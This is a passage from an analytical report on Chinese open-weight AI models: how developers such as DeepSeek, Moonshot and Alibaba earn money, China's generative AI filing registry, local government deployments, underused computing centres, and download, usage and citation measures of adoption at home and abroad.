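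Cheap Chinese models put pressure on the prices of American companies, whose income depends on charging for access to closed models, and some analysts see the release of free weights as an attack on those companies. But DeepSeek's price cuts and free weights put the same pressure on Alibaba and Zhipu, so this pressure alone does not show whom Liang was targeting, if anyone.

State encouragement is weakest as an explanation for the timing of releases. If it were decisive, companies with state investors should have opened first, and releases should have followed policy documents. But DeepSeek was open without any state investors while Zhipu, which had them, stayed closed. Zhipu later opened GLM-4.5, and the simpler explanation is the release of DeepSeek's R1, which Zhipu's product director confirmed was the reason. More state funding also reached Zhipu in that period, and Meinhardt and colleagues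 cite a Reuters story from March 2025 about a $257 million "state-backed funding spree". Interconnects gives a similar account, in which companies probably set the open strategy and the government took it up after DeepSeek's success.

The government may have influenced these decisions mainly by leaving the companies alone. Developers need permits from the Cyberspace Administration of China to operate their services domestically, but Lingua Sinica's writer heard in one late-night conversation that the regulator was keeping its distance so that the industry could grow. Companies seemed to be doing as much as they could before officials stepped in. This is thin evidence, though it is consistent with the absence of any known order to publish or withhold a particular model. Kotasthane and colleagues suggest that R1's positive reception worldwide persuaded officials to delay restrictions they might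 otherwise have imposed.

### How a free model earns money

DeepSeek earns most of its revenue from businesses, according to Liang. Since the MIT licence lets anyone run its models for free, ChinaTalk infers that these customers must be paying for API access. DeepSeek has also reportedly installed its models on the premises of Chinese public bodies, and it may charge for this work.

Liang told investors that DeepSeek sets its API prices to recover the cost of new equipment in about ten months. If the equipment lasts three years, it brings in about 3.6 times what it cost. Wu points out that Liang did not specify whether he meant revenue or profit, so this money may still have to cover electricity, salaries and the next training run. Liang also said that doubling the price would barely reduce use. If so, DeepSeek is choosing to earn considerably less than it could.

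Anyone can download a model's weights and sell access for less than its developer does, but Liang claims not to worry about this. He said DeepSeek wants others to run its models and that few could do it as cheaply. Moonshot and Alibaba evidently do worry, because the licences for K3 and Qwen3.8-Max require large resellers to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 only required very large commercial users to display the model's name. Other companies have shown that they can host a model as large as K3, though not necessarily as cheaply as its developer.

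Yang said that releasing K2's weights brought a different benefit by helping Moonshot find customers, though it did not improve the base model. He gave the example of a start-up that wants a legal assistant, which can train K2 further with its own tools and get very good results. Moonshot profits only if some of these customers later pay for its services, which the K2 licence did not require.

Alibaba can connect free models to income most easily. Its cloud revenue grew 34 percent in the year to the September 2025 quarter, and revenue from AI products more than doubled. Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of this to developers who build on free Qwen models and run them on Alibaba's machines. The link is plausible, but those totals would also include revenue from customers who pay for Alibaba's closed models or use its cloud to run other companies' models.

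### Whether it pays

DeepSeek's revenue has grown. In February 2025 the company calculated that its models could bring in $562,027 on an average day, with computing costs of about $87,000. That was a theoretical maximum because it priced all traffic at R1's full rate, even though the website and app were free. By the summer of 2026 annualized revenue had reached at least $400 million, according to The Information, about twice the 2025 maximum over a full year. Liang told investors that if business demand kept growing the following year, the company would be close to a net profit or might already be making one.

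DeepSeek's June valuation was about 130 times its revenue of $400 million a year. Meinhardt and colleagues put Zhipu's value at about $5.6 billion in December 2025, and by June 2026, when its shares were trading in Hong Kong, it was worth $95 billion. Those prices show that investors do not regard open weights as an obstacle to future profits, but they are much weaker evidence that the companies are profitable now.

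Liang doubts that models will ever be very profitable. He told investors that China has too many companies building them and that he expects three or four to survive, with any difference in profits coming from costs and timing. If technical progress stops, he plans to put everything into selling API access, which he thinks could support a listed company. He also called the business-to-business operation "just a cost line now". That is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of millions of dollars he hoped it would bring in that year, and may be another flaw in the transcript.

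Training costs are rising too. DeepSeek reported spending $294,000 to train R1, and Kotasthane and colleagues cite this figure to argue that DeepSeek's generosity was cheap. But the figure covers only the reasoning training added to V3, a model that had already cost several million dollars to train. Kotasthane and colleagues estimate that training a leading open-weight model costs around $200 million in 2026. For now, DeepSeek relies far more on shareholders than on customers to fund its open models. Its two 2026 funding rounds raised about $23 billion, including roughly $3 billion from Liang. The total equals nearly 60 years of revenue at the $400 million annual rate.

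## What Chinese administrative records show about use at home

AI use is growing quickly in China, but official records track the number of AI products and computing centres better than they track how much people use AI. The internet regulator had listed 1,245 generative AI services by the end of October 2026, and analysts of the list find that private companies filed most entries. At least 72 provincial and city governments had installed DeepSeek by early March 2025. Local governments also helped build hundreds of computing centres, many of which are partly idle.

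### What a filing involves

China's registry began in March 2022 with recommendation algorithms. Companies had to submit details within ten working days of launching a service. Later rules extended this duty to "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for software that generates text, images, audio or video. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, found that this older registration is largely a formality.

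Generative AI services open to the public face a tougher procedure. The developer submits a security self-assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives provincial officials an account to test the model before launch. If the officials dislike the answers, the developer adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes over several rounds. The lawyers agreed that officials care most about politically sensitive and other forbidden content.

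Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang describes companies as merely registering their security assessments, while Sheehan thinks regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The tests before launch support Sheehan's view. The regulator publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate how many developers gave up.

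A company has to file any model it trains itself or adapts from a published one, while a company that only builds a product on someone else's filed model registers separately with a local office. The totals below come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) and, for deep synthesis, from Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*.

| Record | What it covers | Total |
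|---|---|---|
| Deep-synthesis registration | Individual functions that generate content | 3,234 (April 2025) |
| Generative AI filing | Public services with a newly trained or adapted model | 1,245 (October 2026) |
| Application registration | Products that call a model already on file | 955 (October 2026) |

China's generative AI registry had 748 filings and 435 application registrations at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Over the next ten months, filings grew by two-thirds and application registrations more than doubled. More businesses therefore seem to be building on other developers' models, though many of those models may be closed.

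The public record contains little about each product. Trivium China lists the product's name, owner, province and approval date, whether it serves businesses or consumers, and sometimes a brief description. The record has no field for the number of users or the underlying model's licence. But products already on the market must display the name and filing number of the model they use. A researcher could collect these labels and count how many products run on Qwen or DeepSeek, which would measure the domestic spread of open-weight models far better than the registry does.

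### Who files, and where

To analyze filings up to November 2025, Qian combined the generative AI and deep-synthesis lists, left out recommendation algorithms, and sorted the entries by owner, place and purpose. Part of the dataset builds on Trivium China's earlier collection of 3,739 records.

Trivium China found that about 22 percent of those 3,739 tools belonged to organisations with ties to the state. This counts even companies in which a state fund held a small stake, so the private majority would be larger under a stricter definition. State-owned carriers were the most active state companies. Trivium China credits China Mobile with 41 tools, including a ringtone generator, while Qian counts only three China Mobile models. Either kind of count, of tools or of models, could be reported as the "number of Chinese AI models".

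Among public research bodies, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates had at least 30 entries in April 2025. State-affiliated bodies filed a larger share of the tools in poorer regions, including four of Jilin's seven and three of Inner Mongolia's five. Trivium China suspects that only government-linked bodies in these regions have both the money for a project and a political reason to start one.

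Some state companies depend on private developers for AI technology. PetroChina made its oil and gas model with help from Huawei, iFlytek and China Mobile. After DeepSeek's breakthrough, State Grid, the electricity company, announced that it would improve its own model by distilling from DeepSeek. This is one of the clearer cases of a private developer's open release reaching a state-owned industry.

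The regional distribution hardly changed between the two studies. In April 2025 Beijing had 28 percent of the tools, Guangdong 20, Shanghai 16, Zhejiang 10 and Jiangsu 5. Qian's later count gives the same five regions a slightly larger share. Zhejiang's share is modest even though Alibaba and DeepSeek both have their headquarters there, so such counts need to be read with caution. DeepSeek had three entries, while NetEase, a games and internet company, had 37.

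The studies seem to disagree about whether tools are general or narrow, but much of the difference comes from how they classify them. Trivium China puts 54 percent of tools in general-purpose or multimedia categories and concludes that companies were still competing over basic technology. Qian finds that most leading developers focused on particular commercial uses, such as shopping, office work or virtual presenters for online sales. Trivium China's multimedia category includes face-swapping and voice-changing apps, which Qian would probably treat as narrow products. Without that category, general-purpose tools made up only a quarter of the April 2025 total, with education and health well behind.

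### Why Qian sees no central plan

Qian argues that the field is a "free-for-all" because private companies file most of the models, they pursue different products, and local governments use money to compete for them. Xuhui District in Shanghai raised its maximum reward for a filed model from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Dozens of cities in the five leading regions pay between 500,000 and 5 million yuan per filing, and Hangzhou offers 50 million for some foundation models.

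To collect such a reward, a company may file a lightly altered copy of an open model, or file in whichever city pays most. Trivium China found 971 tools with "large model" in their names and thinks most are probably such copies of DeepSeek, Qwen or Llama. Local officials also have reason to welcome high counts, which they can publicize. The Beijing Municipal Government boasts in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) of more than 200 filed models, 30 percent of the national total.

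The timing of entries also supports Qian. Deployments of existing models surged about three months after DeepSeek released R1, and newly developed models surged about six months after. Official review takes two to five months, so many companies must have applied soon after the release. They were responding to a competitor or a new tool, several months before the State Council issued the AI Plus Opinions.

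The evidence against looser central influence is weaker. The central regulator publishes every successful filing and can keep a service off the market, and Qian suspects that the state coordinated an influx of developers in mid-2023. The registry also leaves out military research, overseas services and tools that companies use only internally. Qian's conclusion is sound for the public market up to 2025, but the data ended too early to test the effects of AI Plus. They stop in November 2025, and because filings take time to review, few products inspired by the August 2025 AI Plus text could have appeared by then.

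### DeepSeek in government offices

Zhiding, a Chinese technology think tank, counted 72 provincial and city governments where it considered DeepSeek "fully deployed". *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) describes what several of them installed. Guiyang, a provincial capital in the south-west, used it for a chatbot, the city's complaints hotline and a system that dispatches emergency services. Beijing started with an application that advises businesses on registration and forms at any hour, and promoted it as an "AI civil servant".

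Other cities made the model available to their own staff. Shenzhen put R1 on its government cloud in February 2025 for every agency in the city, according to EyeShenzhen's *DeepSeek-R1 powers SZ's government services* (2025). One of its districts, Longgang, had already installed a copy to support more than 20,000 civil servants, China Daily (2025) reported. Guangzhou placed DeepSeek's model on a private government network, according to *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech* (Jiang, Li and Yuan, 2025).

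Because R1's weights were public, a city could install the model without first negotiating a contract with DeepSeek. That helps explain how so many governments announced installations within seven weeks of its release. Political enthusiasm helped too. In Foshan, a city near Guangzhou, the party newspaper said DeepSeek could support government decision-making, according to The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (2025).

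"Deployed" can therefore mean anything from one advice service to a tool for a whole city's staff, and Zhiding's count gives both equal weight. Longgang's system was meant to support 20,000 people, but the number who use it every week could be much smaller. Thome found no widespread reports of failures by late March 2025, but most of the systems had been running for only a few weeks.

Central officials soon became more cautious. In October 2025 the internet regulator and the NDRC issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* for government bodies. The guidelines encourage the use of AI for paperwork, surveillance and forecasting, but warn against careless adoption and tell lower levels of government to share the systems of higher levels. They do not recommend DeepSeek or any other model. If local governments follow this advice, the number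 of separate installations could fall while use rises.

Some later plans are still proposals. Xiamen's list of more than 100 possible government uses, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mentions DeepSeek a few times and gives a contact for each use, presumably so that companies can offer to build it. The registry covers little of what has followed, because it excludes internal government tools. Up to November 2025, Qian found five medical assistants from public hospitals and seven customer-service assistants from state-controlled banks, and judged that state bodies were "still scratching the surface" of the changes AI Plus called for.

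### Adoption figures in 2026

By December 2025, 602 million people in China used generative AI, according to TMTPost's *Number of Generative AI Users in China Hits 602 Mln* (2026), which cites the official internet survey. That is about 54 percent of internet users and 43 percent of the population. If the AI Plus target of 70 percent by 2027 referred to internet users, China would need roughly 186 million more users. But the State Council never defined whose adoption counts, so the survey cannot show how close China is to the target.

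Reported use has risen much faster. Chinese models processed about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to official figures that Huxiu cites. Divided among 602 million people, the March figure is over 230,000 tokens each per day, the length of a long novel. Few people read or write that much with a chatbot, so companies' software probably generates much of the traffic. The total also includes both open and closed models.

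Claims by local governments need more care. Beijing's city government says its companies' leading models have 1.439 billion registered users, more than the country's whole online population. One person can hold accounts with several services, and some account holders may live abroad. Business registration figures are similarly inflated. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports 55,000 new generative AI companies in six months, over 40 times the number of services the regulator has ever accepted for filing.

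### Computing centres without enough customers

By most measures, the policy of building local computing centres succeeded, as officials planned, funded and finished them. In 2024 the national aim was about 50 centres by 2025, according to Data Center Knowledge's *China’s Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling*. By June 2026 China had more than 500 in use and nearly 400 more planned or under construction, according to official data reported by 赛格大道 (2026) in *全国500座智算中心*.

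In government procurement documents, Reuters (2025) found 2.4 billion yuan of state investment in these centres in 2023 and 24.7 billion in 2024. Another 12.4 billion followed in roughly the first half of 2025, mostly in the far-western region of Xinjiang. Cancellations rose too, from 11 projects in 2023 to more than 100 in the next 18 months. The cancellation figures exclude centres that open but then find no customers, since those still count as completed projects.

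Estimates of idle capacity vary widely. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese news outlets that put the unused share of new capacity as high as 80 percent, according to AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025). But the industry ministry put the share of facilities in use at 71.4 percent for June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026).

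| Rate of use | Origin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 71.4% | Industry ministry, June 2026 | "Overall utilization" of all computing facilities |
| 36.8% | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, 2025 | Chip-hours used as a share of chip-hours available |
| About 30% | Research institute of the server maker Inspur | Average use of AI computing centres |
| Under 30% | A Tencent Cloud manager, 2026 | Work done as a share of the chips' rated power |
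| 20–30% | Four sources interviewed by Reuters, 2025 | Use of data centres |

The second figure is the most useful because readers can check the quantities behind it. The academy, a think tank under the industry ministry, counted about 3.8 billion chip-hours available in 2025 and 1.4 billion used. The ministry's much higher rate probably measures something else, such as how many racks contain equipment, and a centre can have full racks but idle machines. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) separates five measures that people confuse, from the share of racks filled to the share of capacity that brings in paying orders.

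Tencent manager Zhang Jin calculated the company's 30 percent figure by multiplying two averages: chips run at 60 percent of their rated speed and carry 50 percent of a full load. By Zhang's numbers, about half the capacity lacks work, and the remaining loss comes from chips running slowly. Huxiu counts both losses when it concludes that 70 percent of the computing power is "idling". More customers would put the unused capacity to work, but making the chips run faster would require better software and engineering.

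### Why they stood idle

Many AI computing centres are in the wrong place or have the wrong chips. *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (Guo, 2026), by an economist at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, compares each region's capacity with estimated demand. Western China has 33 percent of the capacity and 11 percent of the demand, while the east has 56 percent of the capacity and 74 percent of the demand. Signals from some regions take 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, which is too long for services that need an immediate response. Centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips have more customers than they can serve, but most of those with less popular brands are idle because few programs run well on those chips.

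Use also varies with ownership. The state carriers make money from computing, and the big cloud companies are close to doing so. According to Guo, most of the idle capacity is in small and older centres and in platforms owned by local governments. Medium-sized centres with about 1,000 chips run at 60 to 85 percent when well managed, compared with 25 to 45 percent for most that are state-owned or in western China. Guo accuses many local governments of treating computing like property development, finishing the building and then waiting for tenants.

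Officials had reasons to build data centres anyway. According to 赛格大道, officials' superiors judge them on investment, the number of racks and theoretical computing power, while customers care about cost and reliability. Investors expected the government and state companies to buy whatever they built. The developers included a textile manufacturer and a maker of the flavouring MSG.

Leading developers such as Moonshot were meanwhile short of computing power, but they could not train or serve a model the size of Kimi K3 on small, scattered centres with incompatible chips. Probably little of this local spending, therefore, changed which flagship models appeared. The centres could be more useful for running small open-weight models for local businesses, if the operators had the skills. Use at one centre rose above 80 percent after the supplier's engineers moved in to adjust the system, according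 to Economic Daily's *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026).

### The central response

The NDRC began a nationwide assessment in early 2025. Reuters reports that it tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. One person familiar with the plans said new projects would have to meet a minimum rate of use and have a customer's agreement to buy computing power. The industry ministry also started work with the three state carriers on a network to sell spare capacity, and aimed to standardise the network's connections by 2028.

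By mid-2026 the national network had connected about 70 percent of AI computing resources, according to Huxiu. Connecting a centre makes its spare capacity easier to find, but does not bring it closer to Shanghai or increase the range of software an unpopular chip can run. Economic Daily has called for local governments to give computing vouchers to users instead of subsidising builders, so that customers decide which centres survive. Shanghai and Wenzhou already offer such vouchers, but Wenzhou's have a higher rate for domestic chips, which may steer users towards machines that suit them less well.

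It is too early to say whether the restrictions have worked, because the best estimate of use covers 2025 and the others measure different things. Funding has continued, with Bank of China and its partners promising at least 300 billion yuan in September 2026 for computing projects, including 100 major centres. Securities Times's *智算中心“满载”与“闲置”并存 新一轮算网建设建立风控闭环* (2026) reports that officials now approve projects that already have orders and bring in professional operators. Yet two months earlier, *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) described a nationwide scramble for data centres, with towns and counties winning investments from some major cities.

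## What download, usage and citation counts show about spread abroad

Since the summer of 2025, Chinese developers' open-weight models have had more downloads on Hugging Face than American developers' models. Published estimates of the Chinese share vary from 17 to over 70 percent, mostly because researchers count different things. Most of the counts record where a model's developer is based, not where its users are, so they are only indirect evidence of spread abroad. Two studies that identify users, one through research papers and the other through South Korean developers' accounts, found rapid growth in use outside China.

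### How the main studies count

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025 to study 851,000 models of every kind, including search and image models, with 2.2 billion downloads between them. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 percent of downloads and American developers had 15.8 percent, the first time China had been ahead of the United States. Individuals with no stated organisation had 33.8 percent, and online or international groups had 23.8 percent.

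Lambert and Brand follow a much smaller set, about 1,500 of the main language models released since ChatGPT. They add up downloads from November 2023 onwards, counting every request for a model's files. By this measure, Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, or 56 percent of the total, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

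*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* measures use in science by searching the full text of 21 million research articles for the names of models. One trained classifier then checked whether an ambiguous name, such as Falcon or Gemini, referred to a language model, and another judged whether the researchers had used the model or only mentioned it. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. The resulting count of reported use is better evidence than citations because researchers often cite models they have never run.

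About 40 percent of these papers used only one family of models, such as GPT or Qwen. These papers are the most useful for showing which models researchers prefer, because researchers who compare ten models have not chosen one over the others. In the first half of 2026, 44 percent of the single-family papers used an open-weight family, and 60.5 percent of those used a Chinese one. Chinese open-weight models therefore appeared in about 27 percent of single-family papers. OpenAI's GPT family appeared in 44.2 percent, down from 80.9 percent in 2023.

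### Why 17, 41 and 63 percent can all be correct

Meinhardt and colleagues put the Chinese share at 17.1 percent of downloads in 2025, citing Longpre and colleagues, and at 63 percent of new derivative models in September 2025. The second figure counts each new model once, regardless of how many people downloaded it. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) reported that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over the previous year.

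The counting method changes the answer. Suppose a site has four models and 1,000 downloads in a year. An old American search model has 400 downloads, mostly by automated software. A new Chinese language model has 200, and a new American one has 150. The fourth, a compressed copy of the Chinese model uploaded by volunteers, has 250.

| What the researcher counts | Chinese share |
|---|---|
| Every download, credited to whoever uploaded the files | 200 of 1,000, or 20% |
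| Recent models only, credited to the uploader | 200 of 600, or 33% |
| Language models uploaded by their original developers | 200 of 350, or 57% |
| Recent models only, with copies credited to the original developer | 450 of 600, or 75% |

If programmers also upload ten derivatives in September, seven of them based on the Chinese model, the Chinese share of new derivatives that month is 70 percent, regardless of downloads during the year.

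Longpre and colleagues' 17.1 percent corresponds to the second row, and Lambert and Brand's 56 percent to the third. Three groups that repackage other developers' models, often so the models can run on ordinary computers, accounted for more than 22 percent of recent downloads. When one of these groups repackages a Qwen model, the ranking by country counts downloads of that copy under an online group, not China.

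How individuals and online groups are counted can also explain the 41 percent. Removing both from Longpre and colleagues' figures and recalculating the shares gives China 40 percent and the United States 37 percent. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives Hugging Face's figures as 41 percent and 36.5 percent for February 2025 to February 2026. The two periods overlap by only about half a year, so the close match may be partly luck. But it suggests that most of the gap between 17 and 41 percent comes from how downloads are attributed, not from a sudden rise in Chinese downloads.

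A single project can produce different figures for Chinese models' share of downloads. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* attributes a 44.2 percent share to Longpre and colleagues' work, with 2.7 billion downloads for Chinese models. The paper's whole dataset contains only 2.2 billion downloads, so the number must come from a different count. It probably comes from the project's public dashboard, which uses Hugging Face's published totals and does not remove repeated downloads by the same user.

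The 17 percent figure probably understates how far Chinese models have spread, because it counts many copies of them as other people's models. The derivative share probably overstates how much people use them. About half the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, so many derivatives have hardly any users besides their makers.

### What inflates the counts and what they miss

Automated downloads inflate these counts, as they do the figures for BAAI's search models. A company's test server that downloads a model every night would add 365 downloads a year, even in a study that counts at most one download per user per day. A bank that downloads the same model once and offers it to 10,000 employees would add one.

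Automated downloads raise the counts of small models most, because testing with small models takes little compute. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. Alibaba releases many models of this size. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, slightly more than all the tracked models from Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.

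Lambert and Brand correct for size by dividing a model's downloads a given number of days after release by those of the tenth most downloaded model in its size class at the same age. A score above 1 means the model was downloaded more than that tenth model. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 after 180 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout the period they followed. American developers therefore still make some of the most popular larger models, even though China is far ahead in total downloads.

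Downloads from other platforms make company figures hard to compare. Alibaba said its models had gained more than 3 billion downloads in six months, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). The article compares this with Hugging Face's 2026 figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. But Lambert and Brand had counted only 942 million Qwen downloads in total by March 2026. At February's rate, Qwen would have added about 920 million in six months. Alibaba's figure therefore probably includes downloads from other sites, such as its own ModelScope, or covers a longer period.

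Counts of derivatives depend on definitions too. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models made from Qwen, or over 200,000 including every model tagged with the name. Its summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, put the number at 151,448, with 180 to 210 added a day. 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026) reported more than 170,000 on 1 December, which is about what that daily rate would produce. Alibaba claims over 300,000, possibly because it uses a looser definition or includes other sites.

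OpenRouter's figures measure actual use in tokens. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models' share of open-model tokens there rose from 2.8 percent to 72.7 percent in the 14 months to January 2026. However, OpenRouter gave them data only for the ten most popular open models each month, and the figures leave out closed models.

The Chinese share of use on OpenRouter also depends heavily on the total chosen. Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026) reported that Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion tokens on the service from 3 to 9 August 2026, and American models 9.17 trillion. The Chinese share of those two amounts combined is 79 percent. But Open Source For You's *Alibaba’s Qwen Surpasses 3 Billion Downloads Globally* puts all use on the service that week at 69 trillion tokens, which makes the Chinese share about half. Neither article identifies the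 models that processed the remaining 25.6 trillion.

Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data because the service has a limited set of models and users. It also attracts people who want models they cannot easily buy elsewhere, while a large company may buy access to GPT or Claude directly from the developer. Its rankings can also change quickly. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January the model had 27.2 percent of the open-model tokens that Lambert and Brand tracked.

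龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* reports that open models from all countries handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026 on Vercel, an American platform for building websites and apps. Chinese open models therefore handled at most that share. By contrast, the six most popular models on OpenRouter around the same time were all Chinese. This difference is a good reason not to treat either service as representative of the world market.

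### Who uses Chinese models outside China

Most download studies cannot distinguish users in China from users abroad. Hugging Face reports that people mostly use models and datasets from their own region, so some of the Chinese lead in downloads probably reflects growing use inside China. That growth would be a success for the AI Plus programme but not evidence of influence abroad.

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* separates the two by looking at where a paper's first and last authors work. It then adjusts for publication date and field, since Chinese researchers may publish more in fields that favour open models. These are the estimated chances that a single-family paper used a Chinese open-weight model:

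| First or last author | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Works at a Chinese institution | 2.2% | 37.1% |
| Has a Chinese name, with no known Chinese institution | 0.6% | 15.4% |
| No known link to China | 0.3% | 9.2% |

Use of Chinese open-weight models by researchers with no link to China grew about thirtyfold in three years, to 9.2 percent, but this was still only a quarter of the rate at Chinese institutions. Those researchers also chose other open-weight models, such as Llama, twice as often as Chinese ones. The main weakness is missing data, since the study identified a country for the first or last author in only 39.5 percent of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. The true rate abroad could therefore differ noticeably from 9.2 percent, though the gap between China and elsewhere is probably too large to be due to chance.

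In South Korea, Chinese models have become the most common starting point for new ones. The think tank Rockbridge Network Korea studied 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face from January to August 2026. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) reports that 49.3 percent were built from Chinese models, 35.9 percent from American models and 14.9 percent from South Korean ones. The Chinese share was 1.2 percent in 2023 and 22 percent in 2025. Ma writes for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, but the figures come from South Korean newspapers. They cover published models, so they don't measure what South Korean businesses or the public use.

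Singapore is the clearest case of a foreign government relying on a Chinese model. By December 2025, its national AI programme had decided to build its flagship language model on Alibaba's Qwen3, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. They suggest the decision could bring Alibaba's cloud business more customers in Southeast Asia.

American companies use Chinese models too, sometimes without their customers knowing. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* reports that Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, trained its Composer model from a large Chinese one, and that many American start-ups are building specialised models the same way. Each start-up could serve thousands of customers from a single download. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face CEO* that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate how American models had broken into its systems. Alibaba's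 marketing also lists the computer maker HP and the drug company AstraZeneca among its customers, but does not show how much they use Qwen.

Evidence from Africa is mostly about what companies are selling. Meinhardt and colleagues found that Huawei has offered DeepSeek through its cloud services in South Africa and other parts of sub-Saharan Africa. Rai reports that Alibaba distributes Qwen to businesses in Africa through its own cloud. Neither source gives customer numbers. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), an article by the state news agency Xinhua carried by Guangming Online, says the newest Chinese models are "poised to" help less developed countries catch up. That is a prediction, and the 41 percent share of downloads cited in the article does not show where those downloads took place.

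Latin America is even harder to assess. Longpre and colleagues sort downloads by the developer's location, as do Lambert and Brand, and *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* only separates papers with a link to China from those without one. None of the three can show how common Chinese models are in Brazil or Mexico. A study like the South Korean one could measure this with little effort, at least among local developers who publish their models.

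### How much depends on a few companies

Most measures of Chinese success depend heavily on one developer, though not always the same one:

| Measure | Leading Chinese developer | Its part of the Chinese total |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of recent models, year to August 2025 | DeepSeek | 56% |
| Downloads of main language models to March 2026 | Alibaba | 82% |
| Open-model tokens on OpenRouter, January 2026 | DeepSeek | 43% |
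| Single-family papers with a Chinese open-weight model, early 2026 | Alibaba | 83% |
| South Korean models made from Chinese ones, January to August 2026 | Alibaba | 95% |

Alibaba leads on measures that favor having many small models, such as total downloads and derivatives. DeepSeek does better with large models and has 47 percent of the downloads Lambert and Brand track for models over 250 billion parameters. Few people can run these models on their own machines, but many can buy access to them, so DeepSeek is stronger on OpenRouter than its downloads suggest.

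Excluding Qwen, Chinese developers had about 208 million downloads by March 2026, compared with an American total of 723 million and 476 million for Llama. Without Qwen, some of its users would presumably have chosen another Chinese model, so China would have lost fewer downloads than Qwen's total. Still, the country's lead in downloads depends largely on the release decisions of one private company, which has already withheld the weights of one flagship model.

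State-backed regional labs account for very little of the measured spread of language models. Lambert and Brand's May 2026 lists of the ten most downloaded models in each size class include only two models from such labs, both from Shanghai AI Lab. InternVL3-78B had 6.3 million downloads and a larger InternVL3.5 model had 4.1 million. One small Qwen model had 206.8 million.

These lists do not show the lab's exact share, because an 8-billion-parameter model needed over 30 million downloads to make the top ten in its class, and smaller Intern models could be popular without appearing. The biggest omission is BAAI's popular text-search models, since neither study counts their recent downloads. Including them would give state-backed labs a substantial share of all downloads of Chinese models, but still a very small share of chat-model downloads.

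Counting models also misses the labs' tools and testing platforms. BAAI and Shanghai AI Lab have put more of their effort into these, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026). A developer in Singapore could use one of these tools to improve a Qwen model, and the download figures would show only Qwen.

### Whether users become dependent

Holding a model's weights protects users from losing access to it. Rai notes that a brief ban in the summer of 2026 cut off overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Such a ban could not have stopped a company in Seoul from running a copy of Qwen on its own machines.

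Many users of open-weight models do not hold the weights. A South African business that rents DeepSeek through Huawei's cloud depends on Huawei for pricing and service, much as it would depend on OpenAI for GPT. Meinhardt and colleagues argue that the degree of dependence varies with how much of the system, from hardware to training, comes from a foreign supplier. Unlike a GPT customer, the business could move the same model to another host, but only if a suitable host exists and it can afford the move.

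Users who hold a model's weights still depend on others for improvements. Hugging Face reports that interest in a new open model lasts about six weeks on average before people turn to newer ones. Singapore can keep using Qwen3 indefinitely, but it will eventually want a better model. Alibaba might keep that model closed or release it on stricter terms, as it has done with some of its models in 2026. Users also cannot easily rebuild Qwen3 without its training data. Models with openly available training data accounted for 79.3 percent of downloads in 2022 but about 39 percent in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues.

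A second kind of dependence comes from habit and shared tools. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption helps developers improve their models, and better models attract more users. Each derivative, guide or tool that works with Qwen also makes Qwen more convenient for the next project. According to Hugging Face's summer report, Qwen has become part of the "default workflow" for developers choosing a model to adapt.

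Developers left Llama within about two years when they found something better, and they could leave Qwen just as quickly. Meta's models had Qwen's advantages two years earlier, and in August 2024 developers used them for 44 percent of new derivatives. By February 2026 that share had fallen to 11 percent. On OpenRouter, Meta's share of open-model tokens fell from 37.4 percent to zero in about seven months of 2025. In South Korea, the American share of starting points for new models fell from 79.5 percent in 2023 to 35.9 percent in 2026.

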